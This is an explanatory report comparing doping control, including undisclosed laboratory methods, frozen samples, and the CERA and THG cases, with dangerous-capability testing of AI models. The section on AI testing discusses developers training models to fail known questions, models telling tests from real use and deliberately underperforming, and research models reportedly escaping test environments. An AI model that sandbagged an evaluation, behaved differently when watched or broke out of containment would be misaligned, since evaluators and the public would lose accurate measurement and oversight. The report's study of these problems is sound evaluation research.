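# Undisclosed doping tests and stored samples as a precedent for testing AI models

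## How doping control works and why it is compared with AI testing

Doping control is the system by which sports bodies test athletes for banned substances and penalise those who test positive. Its rule book, the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), dates from 2003, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has revised it several times since. Athletes who know what a laboratory can detect can choose a drug that no test finds, or stop taking a detectable one early enough to test negative. Doping control counters this in two ways. Laboratories sometimes use an undisclosed method, which means that athletes do not know that it exists, how it works or that it is in use at an event. Sports bodies also freeze samples for up to ten years so that laboratories can retest them with later methods. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities face a similar difficulty, because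 a developer who knows the questions can train a model on them.

### From the athlete to the tribunal

In the procedure described by USADA, the US national anti-doping agency, an officer arrives without notice at a competition, a training ground or the athlete's home. From then on, someone keeps the athlete in sight. The athlete picks a sealed vessel from several and provides at least 90 ml of urine while an officer or chaperone of the same gender watches, which makes it hard to substitute someone else's. The athlete then divides the urine between two bottles, A and B, seals them and checks that their code numbers match the number on the box. The form sent to the laboratory shows the code number but not the athlete's name.

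A courier takes the bottles to a laboratory that WADA has accredited. Staff inspect them for leaks and tampering, lock the B sample away and open the A sample. They first screen small portions of it for a long list of substances and for the traces those substances leave in the body. If the screen detects something, the laboratory runs a more targeted test on the A sample to confirm it, and at least two scientists must certify the result before the laboratory reports a positive finding (formally an "adverse analytical finding"). The paperwork from every stage forms a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample and in what condition.

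The report goes to the organisation that ordered the test. Under rules that apply from 1 January 2027, that organisation has 21 days to notify the athlete, according to *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026). The athlete may ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample and may watch the bottle being opened. If the B sample confirms the A sample, or the athlete waives the second analysis, WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) treats the violation as proved. For the more serious drugs, the organisation must suspend the athlete while the case is pending.

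An athlete who contests the charge has a right to a hearing before an impartial panel that is independent of the organisation bringing the case. The panel's decision can be appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. CAS hears the case afresh, so the parties can argue the science in full a second time. Repeating the hearing is expensive, and the 2027 Code allows a case to go straight to a single CAS hearing if the athlete, the prosecuting organisation and WADA all agree. CAS also has an Anti-Doping Division, which makes the initial decision in some cases.

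After a negative result, the laboratory must keep the sample for three months. It then normally disposes of the sample unless an anti-doping organisation asks for longer storage.

Several institutions share the work. WADA writes the Code and the technical standards beneath it, including the International Standard for Laboratories (the laboratory standard), and accredits the laboratories. It does not usually run cases, and even when its own test turns up a violation, under the 2027 Code it designates another organisation to take the case forward. National agencies, the international federation of each sport and the organisers of major events order the tests. Whichever of them ordered a sample, not the athlete, chooses the laboratory and manages the result. The International Testing Agency (ITA) runs testing, storage and retesting for the Olympic Games. It has its own central store and selects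 samples for retesting by assessing risk, using intelligence, laboratory advice and data on the athlete's blood and urine over time. The FEI, the international equestrian federation, explains to its riders that the laboratory has no way of knowing whose sample it has. The laboratory therefore cannot favour an athlete.

### Strict liability

Under the 2027 Code, the presence of a banned substance in an athlete's sample is itself a violation. The prosecuting organisation does not have to show that the athlete intended to take the substance, was careless or knew they had taken it. This rule, called strict liability, is worded the same way in the 2021 edition, which is in force until 31 December 2026. For most substances, any quantity that the laboratory reports is enough. A minority have a decision limit, a measured value above which the laboratory must report a positive.

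Fault matters at the next stage, when the panel sets the penalty. The standard ban for a drug such as testosterone or EPO, a hormone that raises the red blood cell count, is four years. It drops to two if the athlete can show how the drug entered the body and that the violation was not intentional, and there may be no ban if the athlete was not at fault. An athlete who cannot explain how the drug got there can get a shorter ban only through what WADA calls the "narrowest of corridors". In individual sports, an athlete always loses the result from a competition if a test there finds a violation.

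Under strict liability, a case depends almost entirely on the measurement. To defeat the charge rather than just shorten the ban, an athlete has to challenge the method, the handling of the sample or the decision limit. An undisclosed method is therefore contentious, because the defence needs to examine what the laboratory wants to keep secret. Strict liability also makes storing samples useful. A frozen sample still holds evidence of the banned substance years later, when it would be hard to establish what the athlete knew or intended.

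An anti-doping organisation can also charge an athlete with *use* of a substance. Only an accredited or specially approved laboratory can establish a substance's *presence* in a sample, but the organisation can prove use by any reliable means, including admissions, witnesses and work done by other laboratories.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. FEI concedes that conventional tests struggle to detect small, intermittent doses and newly designed drugs, and that doping programmes have become more scientific in exploiting these weaknesses. Some substances, including testosterone and EPO, are detectable for only hours or days after a dose, according to *Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* (2026), which estimates that testing costs more than $800 per sample. Testing everyone all the time is therefore unrealistic. Keeping a test method undisclosed deprives athletes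 of the information they need to time a dose, and freezing samples gives chemists more time to develop better tests.

### Dangerous capability assessment and the problem of secrecy

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests, and so do government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested several models before release. Evaluators give the model tasks and use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what it can do, a process called elicitation. They then compare its performance with a threshold that the developer or the government has set.

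AI test results can affect which protections a company applies to a model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines the evidence behind one such decision. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and cited its models' growing knowledge in this area.

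If evaluators publish such a test, the questions can end up in training data. The best recent evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, the public question sets that developers use to compare models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four publicly available models a benchmark question and let them keep writing after the answer. It counted a leak only when a model went on to reproduce in full another test item, with its reference answer, that was not in its prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, in one case copying a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When leaked items earned no credit, the Baidu model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it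 has also memorised, but the word-for-word copying is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test.

Test questions can get into a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists deliberate inclusion as one route among several. Developers who collect text from the web in bulk can also pick up test files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions.

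Developers want high scores on benchmarks but have a reason to want low ones on dangerous capability assessments, because a high score for helping with weapons may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. The closest equivalent of doping would be to train a model to fail the known questions while it keeps the underlying ability. Leaked programming problems show that published test material spreads, but not that anyone has trained a model this way. Unlike a urine sample, a model may also react to the test itself. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and it warns of models that deliberately underperform.

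In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how a company can game a test of something harmful. Software in the cars used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise the official US test, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. They suggest that Volkswagen probably needed detailed knowledge of the test procedure to write such precise software. An AI developer would need less ingenuity, because it usually knows when an outside evaluation is taking place and the evaluators' questions normally pass through its own servers, where it could record them.

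Keeping the tests secret is the obvious remedy, but outsiders then have to take the evaluator's word for the result. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a private test may not measure what the evaluator says it measures, and that an evaluator who also sells services to developers could bias it in favour of paying clients. Secrecy can also make the test itself worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after an outside audit of one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach.

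Developers' own secrecy makes the problem worse. Companies grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

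Economic theory partly supports secrecy. Truong and colleagues review models in which one party sets a measure and another tries to score well on it. In most of these models, some opacity or randomness is better if the second party would otherwise game the measure. Openness can be better if that party would use the information to make real improvements. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose methods stay private. Anti-doping already has a version of both, with a public Code, accredited laboratories and rules on which details of a method a laboratory may withhold.

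### The comparison

Truong and colleagues take their precedents from the SAT, the American university admission test, and from US government trials of face recognition, and Bucknall and colleagues take theirs from car emissions. Neither group mentions doping control, and no published work appears to compare AI testing with anti-doping at any length. Publications that discuss both fields treat AI as a tool for detecting doping or evading it. *Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* uses race results to pick out athletes who merit closer checks, and Francesco Botrè, who directs the accredited laboratory in Rome, told Euronews (2025) that athletes who dope are probably already using AI to try to beat the tests. The case for treating sport as a precedent therefore has to rest on the anti-doping record itself, and it depends on three claims.

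1. **Secrecy stops people preparing for the test.** For this to hold, a method has to stay unknown until laboratories use it, and it has to catch people whom an announced method would have missed. The AI equivalent is an assessment whose content the developer has not seen.

2. **Storage lets better tests reach back in time.** The sample has to survive in usable condition, and the rules must still allow a case when the better test arrives. An AI evaluator would store a snapshot, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) with whatever is needed to run it as it ran then.

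3. **Tribunals have accepted both.** This claim needs the most care, because a panel can uphold a result from a new method without approving of secrecy. It may have done so only after the athlete's experts had seen the data. If CAS required full disclosure once a case began, the precedent would cover surprise before the test and not confidentiality after it.

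## What laboratories must disclose and what they may keep quiet

Before a case reaches CAS, WADA's rules for laboratories determine much of what an athlete can learn about a test. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021) expires with the 2021 Code, and the *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) replaces it in 2027. The new edition keeps most of the earlier wording on secrecy and tightens it in a few places.

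### Degrees of secrecy

Anyone can read the Prohibited List, which names the banned substances and methods, and the technical documents, which set binding rules for laboratories on particular kinds of analysis. WADA indexes the technical documents on its website and revises them in consultation with laboratories and sports bodies. Decision limits are also public, and German Sport University Cologne's open web page *Decision limits for doping substances* refers to the document that sets them. Another published document sets a minimum level of analysis for each sport, and WADA (2023) describes it as mandatory for every organisation that has signed the Code.

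WADA can introduce a new testing method without warning athletes, but it must give notice of a stricter decision limit. When a new technical document lowers a limit, laboratories may not apply the lower value to samples collected before the document takes effect. If an earlier sample exceeds only the new limit, they must report it as negative and note what they found. A change that helps the athlete, such as a higher limit, applies as soon as WADA approves and publishes it.

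Scientific journals describe the chemistry of most detection methods, but not how well individual laboratories perform them. WADA publishes a concentration at which every laboratory must be able to detect a given drug. For many drugs, a laboratory that can identify a smaller amount should report that too, but athletes can't look up how small an amount the best laboratory can detect.

WADA issues laboratories "technical notes" with detailed advice on how to carry out particular analyses, and it does not publish them. One covers isotope-ratio mass spectrometry (IRMS), which uses the carbon in a steroid to tell synthetic testosterone from the body's own. *WADA IRMS Technical Document update and further documentation guidance* (Barroso, 2023), a set of workshop slides, lists this note beside the public technical documents. Anyone can read the criteria for a positive finding by this method, but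 only laboratories receive the note. The 2021 standard restricts the notes to laboratories. The 2027 standard adds that they are confidential, and allows a laboratory to show paper copies, in confidence, to the inspectors who accredit it under the general ISO standard for testing laboratories.

Athletes do not know which analyses a laboratory will run on their samples at an event. The organisation that orders the tests can add special analyses to the routine ones, such as isotope ratio mass spectrometry (IRMS) or tests for growth hormone and blood transfusions. Athletes can look up the published minimum for their sport, but the organisation chooses any analyses beyond it, and laboratory staff must keep the organisation's information confidential. This makes it hard to work out how long a drug will stay detectable in practice, because that depends on which analyses the laboratory runs and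 how sensitive its instruments are.

A new method is most secret after a laboratory validates it and before anyone announces it. The test for CERA, a long-acting form of EPO, was at this stage during the 2008 Tour de France. Under the 2021 standard, a laboratory must validate any new method for a major event at least a month before testing for the event begins, but that provision sets no date for telling athletes.

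### What laboratory staff may say

Article 8.5 of the 2027 standard contains three bans. Paragraph (c) forbids staff and consultants to advise athletes "or others" on how to mask a drug, change how the body processes it or otherwise avoid a positive finding. Paragraph (d) forbids them to give an athlete, or anyone in the athlete's entourage, information about a test method that "could be used to avoid the detection of doping". This ban is wider than paragraph (c) in one respect, because it covers information that could help a cheat even if nobody intended it to. Paragraph (e) forbids staff to help an athlete avoid giving a representative sample, for instance by advising on detection windows, the periods during which a test can find a drug.

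A comment on paragraph (d) exempts scientific publications, conference presentations and general talks to educate athletes and students. A chemist can therefore publish a detection method in a journal but cannot tell a particular cyclist how to evade it. The 2021 standard has the same three bans in almost the same words, but its exception follows all three, while the 2027 exception belongs only to paragraph (d). The change probably makes little difference, because a research paper on masking agents is not advice on how to escape a test, but the earlier layout protected researchers more clearly.

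Breaking these rules can cost the laboratory its accreditation. Staff can lose their jobs or, where the law provides for it, face criminal charges.

Laboratories may keep some information from athletes, but they must share what they learn within the anti-doping system. Under Article 8.4 of the 2027 standard, a laboratory that learns of a new doping substance, method or practice must tell WADA within 60 days, the same deadline as in the 2021 standard. The laboratory should report signs of a new or rarely detected drug as soon as possible. Once WADA has been told that athletes are using something new, it must inform all the laboratories immediately. Under the 2027 standard, a laboratory that does too little to share what it knows risks suspension.

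The article does not require anyone to tell athletes. A comment lists several acceptable ways of sharing knowledge, from contacting WADA directly to publishing research. Publishing in a journal lets outside scientists check the work but also warns anyone using the drug, whereas a private message to WADA warns no one but leaves the checking to the laboratories themselves.

### What an accused athlete receives

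After a positive finding, an athlete can ask for the laboratory documentation package, a file of the records that support the result. WADA's 2004 laboratory standard already had a section on it. The athlete has to request the package through the organisation that ordered the test or the one managing the case, not directly from the laboratory. Under the 2027 standard, the laboratory should send the package within 15 days of a request, and only to the organisation managing the case or to WADA.

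WADA's *Laboratoriskās dokumentācijas paketes* (2021), the Latvian edition of a technical document in force since January 2022, lists the contents of a laboratory documentation package. The chain-of-custody records identify everyone in the laboratory who handled the sample, with their signatures or initials and job titles. They also record the sample's condition on arrival and link the number on the bottle to the laboratory's own code.

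The rest of the package mainly concerns the confirmation test. It includes the instrument's readings for the athlete's sample and for two controls, one with the drug and one without. A summary table compares the athlete's readings with WADA's criteria for identifying the drug. The laboratory must also document any departure from its written procedure. If the substance has a decision limit, the package also contains the calibration curve, three separate measurements and their average, and a statement on measurement uncertainty. An independent chemist can use these records to check that the laboratory identified the right substance, that the controls worked and that no one mixed up the samples.

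The package is much less useful for judging whether the method itself is sound. It names the laboratory's operating procedure but does not include it. The laboratory does not have to supply its quality-management papers, its record in WADA's proficiency tests, or its validation data, which are the results of experiments it ran to establish how sensitive and reliable the method is. WADA tells laboratories to include only the listed items, and a package that departs from the requirements does not invalidate the positive finding.

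These gaps matter most when a method is new. The defence can look in journals for validation studies of an established test, but the laboratory may hold the only evidence of how often an unpublished test goes wrong. The athlete also starts at a disadvantage because the Code presumes that WADA-approved methods are valid.

The athlete also cannot hire the laboratory's scientists to supply the missing information. Article 5.4.5 of the 2027 standard requires a laboratory to provide evidence or expert testimony on its own results when a case calls for it. The organisations involved, WADA or the hearing panel may request this in writing. The laboratory must not give expert testimony "directly" to athletes or their lawyers. The 2021 standard has the same ban without the word "directly". The added word makes it clearer that a laboratory expert called by the panel may answer the athlete's questions,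 which the earlier text also allowed.

Other rules further limit the defence's options. Accredited laboratories must not accept samples from athletes. They can analyse a food supplement that an athlete claims was contaminated only if the organisation managing the case agrees or the panel requests it. The defence cannot use a negative hair or nail test to counter a positive urine or blood test.

### How WADA tests the laboratories

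Athletes cannot inspect a laboratory's methods, so they depend on WADA to do it. WADA sends every accredited laboratory proficiency samples whose contents WADA already knows. The 2021 standard requires at least 15 blind samples and five double-blind samples a year. With a blind sample, the laboratory knows that WADA is testing it but does not know what the sample contains. A double-blind sample arrives from an anti-doping organisation among ordinary athletes' samples, and the laboratory should not be able to tell it apart from them.

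Some samples contain no banned substance. In others, WADA's supplier has added something to hide a drug or confuse the analysis. WADA prefers to use urine from volunteers who took the drug under controlled conditions, because it is more realistic than clean urine with the drug added afterwards. Laboratories may not tune their instruments for a proficiency sample, and they may not discuss a blind sample with one another until all of them have reported their results.

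Double-blind samples are the better test, because a laboratory cannot take extra care over a sample it does not recognise, but they are harder to organise. According to an article from AIMS, an umbrella body for sports federations, anti-doping organisations have to slip them into their own testing programmes on a strict schedule and with an unbroken chain of custody.

When a laboratory measures the amount of a substance, WADA calculates how far its answer is from the correct one:

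z = (laboratory's average − assigned value) ÷ target standard deviation

Under the 2021 standard, a z-score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory and the laboratory must explain it to WADA. A score between 2 and 3 calls for an internal investigation. Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024) note in *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* that WADA has long used generic statistical methods for these evaluations, and they present a new approach.

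The 2021 standard penalizes false positives more heavily than missed drugs. A laboratory gets 20 penalty points for a false positive caused by a technical error and 10 for a false negative. Promptly correcting such a false positive removes 10 points, and self-reporting it usually removes another five. A laboratory faces suspension, or a ban on the analysis concerned, if it reaches 20 points in one round of proficiency tests or 30 across all its work in 12 months.

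The 2027 standard keeps a points system in a separate document and adds limits on false results. The table gives the number within 12 months that can lead to suspension or a restriction.

| Type of error | Proficiency samples only | Proficiency and routine samples together |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives | 2 | 3 |
| False negatives | 3 | 4 |
| Any mixture of the two | no separate limit | 4 |

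Errors count separately only if their causes are unrelated. These limits apply even if the laboratory has since corrected the faults. A single false positive is enough if an athlete suffered consequences from it. During a major event, a laboratory that reports a false positive must stop using the method at once, find the cause within 24 hours and correct it within 48. If it used the faulty procedure to report earlier samples as positive, it must also reanalyse those samples.

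Twenty samples a year are enough to expose a badly run laboratory, but not a rare error. A laboratory that wrongly reported 1% of clean samples as positive would get through 20 clean samples without a mistake about 82% of the time. In practice some of the 20 contain drugs, so the check on false positives is even weaker. WADA can also inspect a laboratory without warning and take samples for another laboratory to reanalyse.

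Proficiency testing can also cover a method that WADA has not made public. Under the 2021 standard, WADA can send laboratories an "educational" round of samples and require them to pass it before they use a new procedure on athletes' samples. This is a safeguard against a faulty secret test because several laboratories try the method first, although the people doing the checking all belong to the same system.

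### The charge that laboratories close ranks

An athlete's lawyer could fairly complain that the people who know most about a test are available mainly to the other side. Both editions of the standard say a laboratory need not give outsiders its proficiency results, on the ground that WADA and the accreditation bodies already review them. An athlete therefore cannot use those records to find out whether the laboratory has made the same mistake before. In a section on medical and forensic work, both editions also advise laboratories against testimony that would "intentionally question" the scientific validity of anti-doping work. The 2021 edition forbids staff to undermine the anti-doping programme, and the 2027 edition adds the words "or WADA".

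Oversight is also concentrated in a small group of professionals. WADA's laboratory expert group approves the confidential technical notes, manages accreditation and recommends suspensions. The teams that inspect a laboratory may include directors of other accredited laboratories.

WADA's defenders can answer that the same standard requires honest evidence. Staff who testify must give "independent, scientifically valid expert testimony", and the hearing panel can call them. The passage about questioning anti-doping science uses "should", which the 2027 standard defines as a recommendation, while its binding rules use "shall". Before reporting a positive, the laboratory must consider anything that might cast doubt on it, such as contamination or a natural source of the substance, and at least two scientists must independently certify the result. Keeping laboratories from working for the defence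 also has a practical purpose, because an expert who advised athletes on how a test could fail would be telling them how to beat it.

Laboratory scientists do criticise WADA's rules in other settings. In comments on a draft of the laboratory standard (WADA, 2019), Günter Gmeiner, then director of the accredited laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, warned that some sections contradicted the ISO standard. But commenting on a draft is much easier than telling a tribunal that a colleague's method is unreliable.

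The reply is more convincing about individual results than about methods. Two reviewers and a documentation package can catch a swapped sample or a misread chart. But if all the laboratories use methods with the same hidden flaw, they may agree on the wrong answer. Proficiency tests will reveal the flaw only if WADA happens to include a sample that triggers it. An outside scientist might spot it sooner, but would need the validation data that the package leaves out.

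## Developing a test before athletes know it exists

CERA, short for continuous erythropoietin receptor activator, is a long-acting form of EPO. The Swiss company Roche developed it to treat anaemia caused by kidney disease, and sells it as Mircera. In July 2008 a French laboratory found it in the urine of a Tour de France rider, and that autumn the laboratory also found it in blood that three other riders had given in July. Officials said the case showed that testers had got ahead of the cheats, but the drug had already been on sale for almost a year when the test surprised the riders. Another story from that summer, that the drug contained a hidden marker, was false.

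### Why riders trusted the drug

Roche made CERA by attaching a chain of polyethylene glycol (PEG), a synthetic polymer, to the EPO molecule. The chain weighs about 30 kilodaltons, which roughly doubles the molecule's weight. German Sport University Cologne's *CERA (Mircera®)* gives the drug's half-life as about 133 hours (five and a half days), compared with 4 to 12 hours for unmodified EPO, so patients and doping cyclists need fewer injections.

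A molecule this large has trouble getting through the kidney's filters, so very little of it reaches the urine. That mattered because testers seldom collected blood. Only 147 of the 10,369 doping tests that France's anti-doping agency, AFLD, carried out in 2008 used it, according to the agency's *Rapport d'activité 2008*. Weislo's *WADA ahead of the curve with Mircera*, published during the Tour, reported a rumour that the kidneys blocked CERA and that urine tests could not find it. The Cologne laboratory assumes that the riders believed this, which is plausible, though the assumption rests on their behaviour rather than on anything they said.

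### What Roche gave the testers

Roche and WADA began working together in 2004, when the drug CERA was still in clinical trials. According to Fierce Pharma's *Roche helps catch cheating athletes*, the cooperation began when those trials suggested that CERA could improve athletic performance. After the first positive test, WADA's spokesman said the agency had received the molecule "well in advance". Roche also supplied the antibodies and other reagents that a laboratory needs to detect the drug.

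WADA's president, John Fahey, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that "there was in fact a molecule placed in the substance well in advance", according to the Daily Herald. WADA's spokesman then said that nobody had inserted a marker and that listeners might have misinterpreted Fahey. Roche's *Statement* (2008), issued on 25 July, also denied the story. BikeRadar's *Tour update* suggests that the confusion came from Mircera's PEG chain, an extra molecule that Roche added to make the drug last longer.

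If Fahey had been right, the case would be a poor model for other drugs, because few companies seem likely to alter a medicine to help sports bodies. Handing over a sample and some reagents is much easier for a manufacturer.

### Finding CERA in urine and blood

Laboratories already had a urine test for EPO, which French scientists had published in 2000. It uses isoelectric focusing, which separates molecules by electric charge. Natural and manufactured EPO differ in charge because they carry slightly different sugar groups. The test has four main steps.

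1. The chemist uses an antibody to extract EPO from about 18 ml of urine, and then concentrates it.
2. The chemist puts the extract on a gel whose acidity changes from one end to the other, and applies a voltage. Each form of EPO moves along the gel until it reaches the point where it has no net charge.
3. A second antibody attaches to the EPO, and a chemical reaction produces light wherever the antibody has settled.
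4. The chemist compares the resulting pattern of bands with the patterns of natural EPO and of known drugs.

This might not have worked for CERA, because the PEG chain could have covered the places where the antibodies attach. The French laboratory, at Châtenay-Malabry outside Paris, compared images made with and without the antibodies. The patterns were identical, so the antibodies could still reach their targets. Pure CERA formed seven bands, clearly separate from those of natural EPO.

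The method could detect about 3 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of CERA per ml of urine, but the drug does not pass easily into urine, so a rider with CERA in his blood could pass a urine test one day and fail it on another. More of the drug reaches the urine after hard exercise, which makes the kidneys let more protein through. Over 11 days one Tour rider gave two blood samples, both clearly positive, and four urine samples. Two of the urine samples clearly contained CERA, and their protein levels were high, at 429 and 227 mg per litre. The other two had 60 and 36 mg per litre. One of these showed only traces of the drug, and the other showed no EPO of any kind, natural or manufactured.

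Testing blood avoids this problem. The French laboratory adapted isoelectric focusing to blood, while the Lausanne laboratory developed a faster test specifically for CERA. *How to detect blood doping* (Lamon, Giraud and colleagues, 2009) describes the Lausanne test. It is an ELISA, a standard kind of test in which antibodies on a plastic plate capture the molecule and an enzyme produces a signal that shows how much is present. Roche supplied the antibodies and other materials, and two of its scientists co-wrote the paper.

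Six healthy men each received a single 200-microgram injection, three under the skin and three into a vein. One man's blood returned to normal after eight days, while others still had detectable CERA after 27 days. Neither the route of injection nor anything else the researchers measured explained the difference.

The laboratory also ran the test on 140 serum samples that contained no CERA. The highest reading was 37 picograms per ml, and the researchers set the cut-off at 100. At that level the test produced no false positives and had a sensitivity of 80% over the four weeks after an injection. A cut-off of 50 would have raised the sensitivity only to 82%. Finding no false positives in 140 samples doesn't rule out a true rate of about 2%, but the wide gap between 37 and 100 makes a rate that high unlikely. The Lausanne team also proposed using the ELISA for screening and isoelectric focusing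 for confirmation, so that a case would not depend on one test.

### The 2008 Tour de France

In 2008, AFLD planned the testing at the Tour for the first time because the UCI, the international cycling federation, had withdrawn from the race. The UCI also refused to give AFLD its blood data on the riders, according to the French government's reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 5929*.

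AFLD therefore collected its own. On 3 and 4 July, before the start in Brest, it took blood from all 180 riders, and the Lausanne laboratory analysed it. AFLD wanted the results to choose whom to test later, not to punish anyone directly, so it could use a fairly simple blood profile. It gave the riders their results in person and suggested that some show them to their team doctor because of a possible health risk. That may have alerted a few riders that their values looked odd, but it would not have helped anyone who had recently injected a drug with a half-life of more than five days. On 15 July, the first rest day, AFLD took blood from 29 riders for comparison.

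Three riders failed the urine tests in July. Cyclingnews' *Piepoli and Schumacher Tour de France samples positive for CERA* reports that AFLD had targeted two of them, Manuel Beltrán and Riccardo Riccò, and picked the third, Moisés Dueñas, at random. Beltrán and Dueñas tested positive for EPO. Riccò was the first rider to test positive for CERA, in a sample from the time trial on stage four. He won stages six and nine before the result came out, left the race with his whole team on 17 July, and later confessed.

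The laboratory had also seen signs of CERA in urine from three other riders, but they were too weak to report as positive. AFLD decided to test the riders' blood samples, which were still in Lausanne. On 17 September its president, Pierre Bordry, said that the samples had come back to France and that testing had begun, according to Associated Press' *Cycling*. The government's reply dates the retests to late September. Both dates may be right, since Cyclingnews describes a delay and then a resumption around the end of the month.

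The French laboratory tested two blood samples from each of the four riders whose urine had been positive or suspicious. All eight contained CERA. Besides Riccò, the riders were:

- Stefan Schumacher, who had won both time trials and worn the leader's yellow jersey for two days
- Leonardo Piepoli, who had won stage 10
- Bernhard Kohl, who had finished third overall.

Schumacher's team manager said that the UCI had tested him 13 times that year, according to DW's *Cyclist Caught Doping* (2008).

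Some sources give larger numbers. AFLD's annual report lists 13 findings of CERA for 2008, three in urine and ten in blood, but these are samples rather than people. According to a French Sénat document, AFLD found 22 abnormal results from 13 riders at the 2008 Tour. Those results cannot all be for CERA, because the government counted only four riders who had used it.

AFLD later retested samples from 17 more riders and found no CERA, as Cyclingnews' *AFLD* reported. This suggests the original selection was good, but it does not prove the 17 were clean. In the Lausanne experiment, one man's injection became undetectable after eight days, so a rider who had last used the drug in mid-June might have had none left to detect by the start of the race.

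### How far behind the testers were

Bordry wrote in AFLD's annual report that the case disproved the old claim that testers are always one step behind. WADA and the UCI made similar statements during the Tour. Stokes (2008), in *CERA's shadow casts doubt*, checked the dates with Roche and found that the European Union had approved Mircera in July 2007. Roche announced an immediate launch in Germany and Britain at the time. Riders could therefore have used the drug at the 2007 Tour of Spain, the 2007 world championships and the 2008 Giro d'Italia. Kohl said he had first heard of it in 2007. UCI president Pat McQuaid said the organisation had not known of its use in the sport until Riccò tested positive.

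Athletes may have used CERA before July 2007, but the evidence is weak. A Spanish news report listed CERA among the substances that police seized from the doctor Eufemiano Fuentes in May 2006. Stokes could not confirm the report. McQuaid said the UCI had seen no mention of CERA in the Fuentes documents, and Roche said it had no reports of missing supplies.

By December 2008 nobody had run a CERA test on any sample from before that summer. Riccò and Emanuele Sella had both starred in that year's Giro and later tested positive for the drug, but the race director ruled out retesting. Time was also short because, as McQuaid pointed out, the three-month storage rule already applied to urine. The Tour retests took about three months. AFLD (2009), a decision on one unnamed rider, lists a blood test on 4 July and a first laboratory report on 3 October, 91 days later. For another rider, the dates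 in AFLD (2008) are 3 July and 10 October, 99 days apart.

The testers were still much quicker than they had been with ordinary EPO. The International Olympic Committee banned EPO in 1990, but scientists did not publish a urine test until 2000. Jonathan Vaughters, who managed a rival team, told Stokes that the CERA test was like having an EPO test in 1990. Testers did catch CERA early, as his comparison suggests, but some athletes still had time to benefit from the drug.

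### The steroid in the syringe

THG (tetrahydrogestrinone) was a steroid designed to escape detection. No legitimate manufacturer made it, so none could give WADA a sample. Testers learned of it from an informant.

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told USADA that Victor Conte, who ran a California company called BALCO, was supplying athletes with an undetectable steroid. The University of Bristol identifies the caller as Trevor Graham, a coach. A used syringe arrived the next day, and USADA sent some of its contents to the anti-doping laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

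According to USADA's published timeline, UCLA detected an unknown steroid in the week of 16 June and called it "Compound X". That same week, athletes at the US athletics championships near San Francisco gave routine urine samples, which no laboratory could yet test for the drug. UCLA worked out the steroid's structure in July and checked it by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are connected. USADA asked an Australian government laboratory to make a pure supply for comparison, and a chemist at the University of Minnesota to verify the structure independently. In August, USADA sent some of the drug to a primate research centre in Texas so scientists could study it in live animals.

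Once it had a working test, USADA retested 350 stored urine samples from the championships and 100 from random tests outside competition, according to the Taipei Times (2003). On 23 September UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive for THG. If all five came from those 450 samples, about 1% were positive.

USADA announced the discovery in mid-October, just over four months after the phone call. It said in its public statement that UCLA had reported the positives "in the last few days", which does not match the September date in the timeline. The statement may refer to later or more formal reports. UCLA did not send the method to the other accredited laboratories until the end of October.

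Five athletes, including the British sprinter Dwain Chambers, received bans after testing positive for THG. The sprinters Kelli White and Alvin Harrison received bans without testing positive for it, because USADA had other evidence that they had used drugs.

### What a surprise test needs

Both laboratories had the drug before they could identify it in an athlete's sample. A company can provide a drug years in advance, while an informant usually provides it once athletes are already using it. UCLA started late but went from receiving the syringe to its first positives in less than 16 weeks. WADA had CERA from 2004, but the first positive came a year after the drug went on sale. Early access helps only if testers then choose the right athletes and, for CERA, collect blood.

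A laboratory that wants to surprise athletes who use a banned drug needs its method checked by a small group of people who can keep it secret. For the steroid THG, that group included scientists in Australia, Minnesota and Texas, as well as federal investigators. This shows that outsiders can check a method while it stays secret for a few months.

The checks on the CERA blood test were less complete when the French laboratory used it to report Tour riders positive in October 2008. The Lausanne team did not publish its validation until 2009. According to its annual report, the French laboratory expected an audit in June 2009 to extend its accreditation to EPO in blood. There is still good reason to trust the results, because the technique was well established for urine, and Riccò's blood result agreed with both his urine result and his confession. But riders who wanted to challenge the blood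 test in October 2008 had little published work to consult, and some athletes caught for CERA later appealed to CAS.

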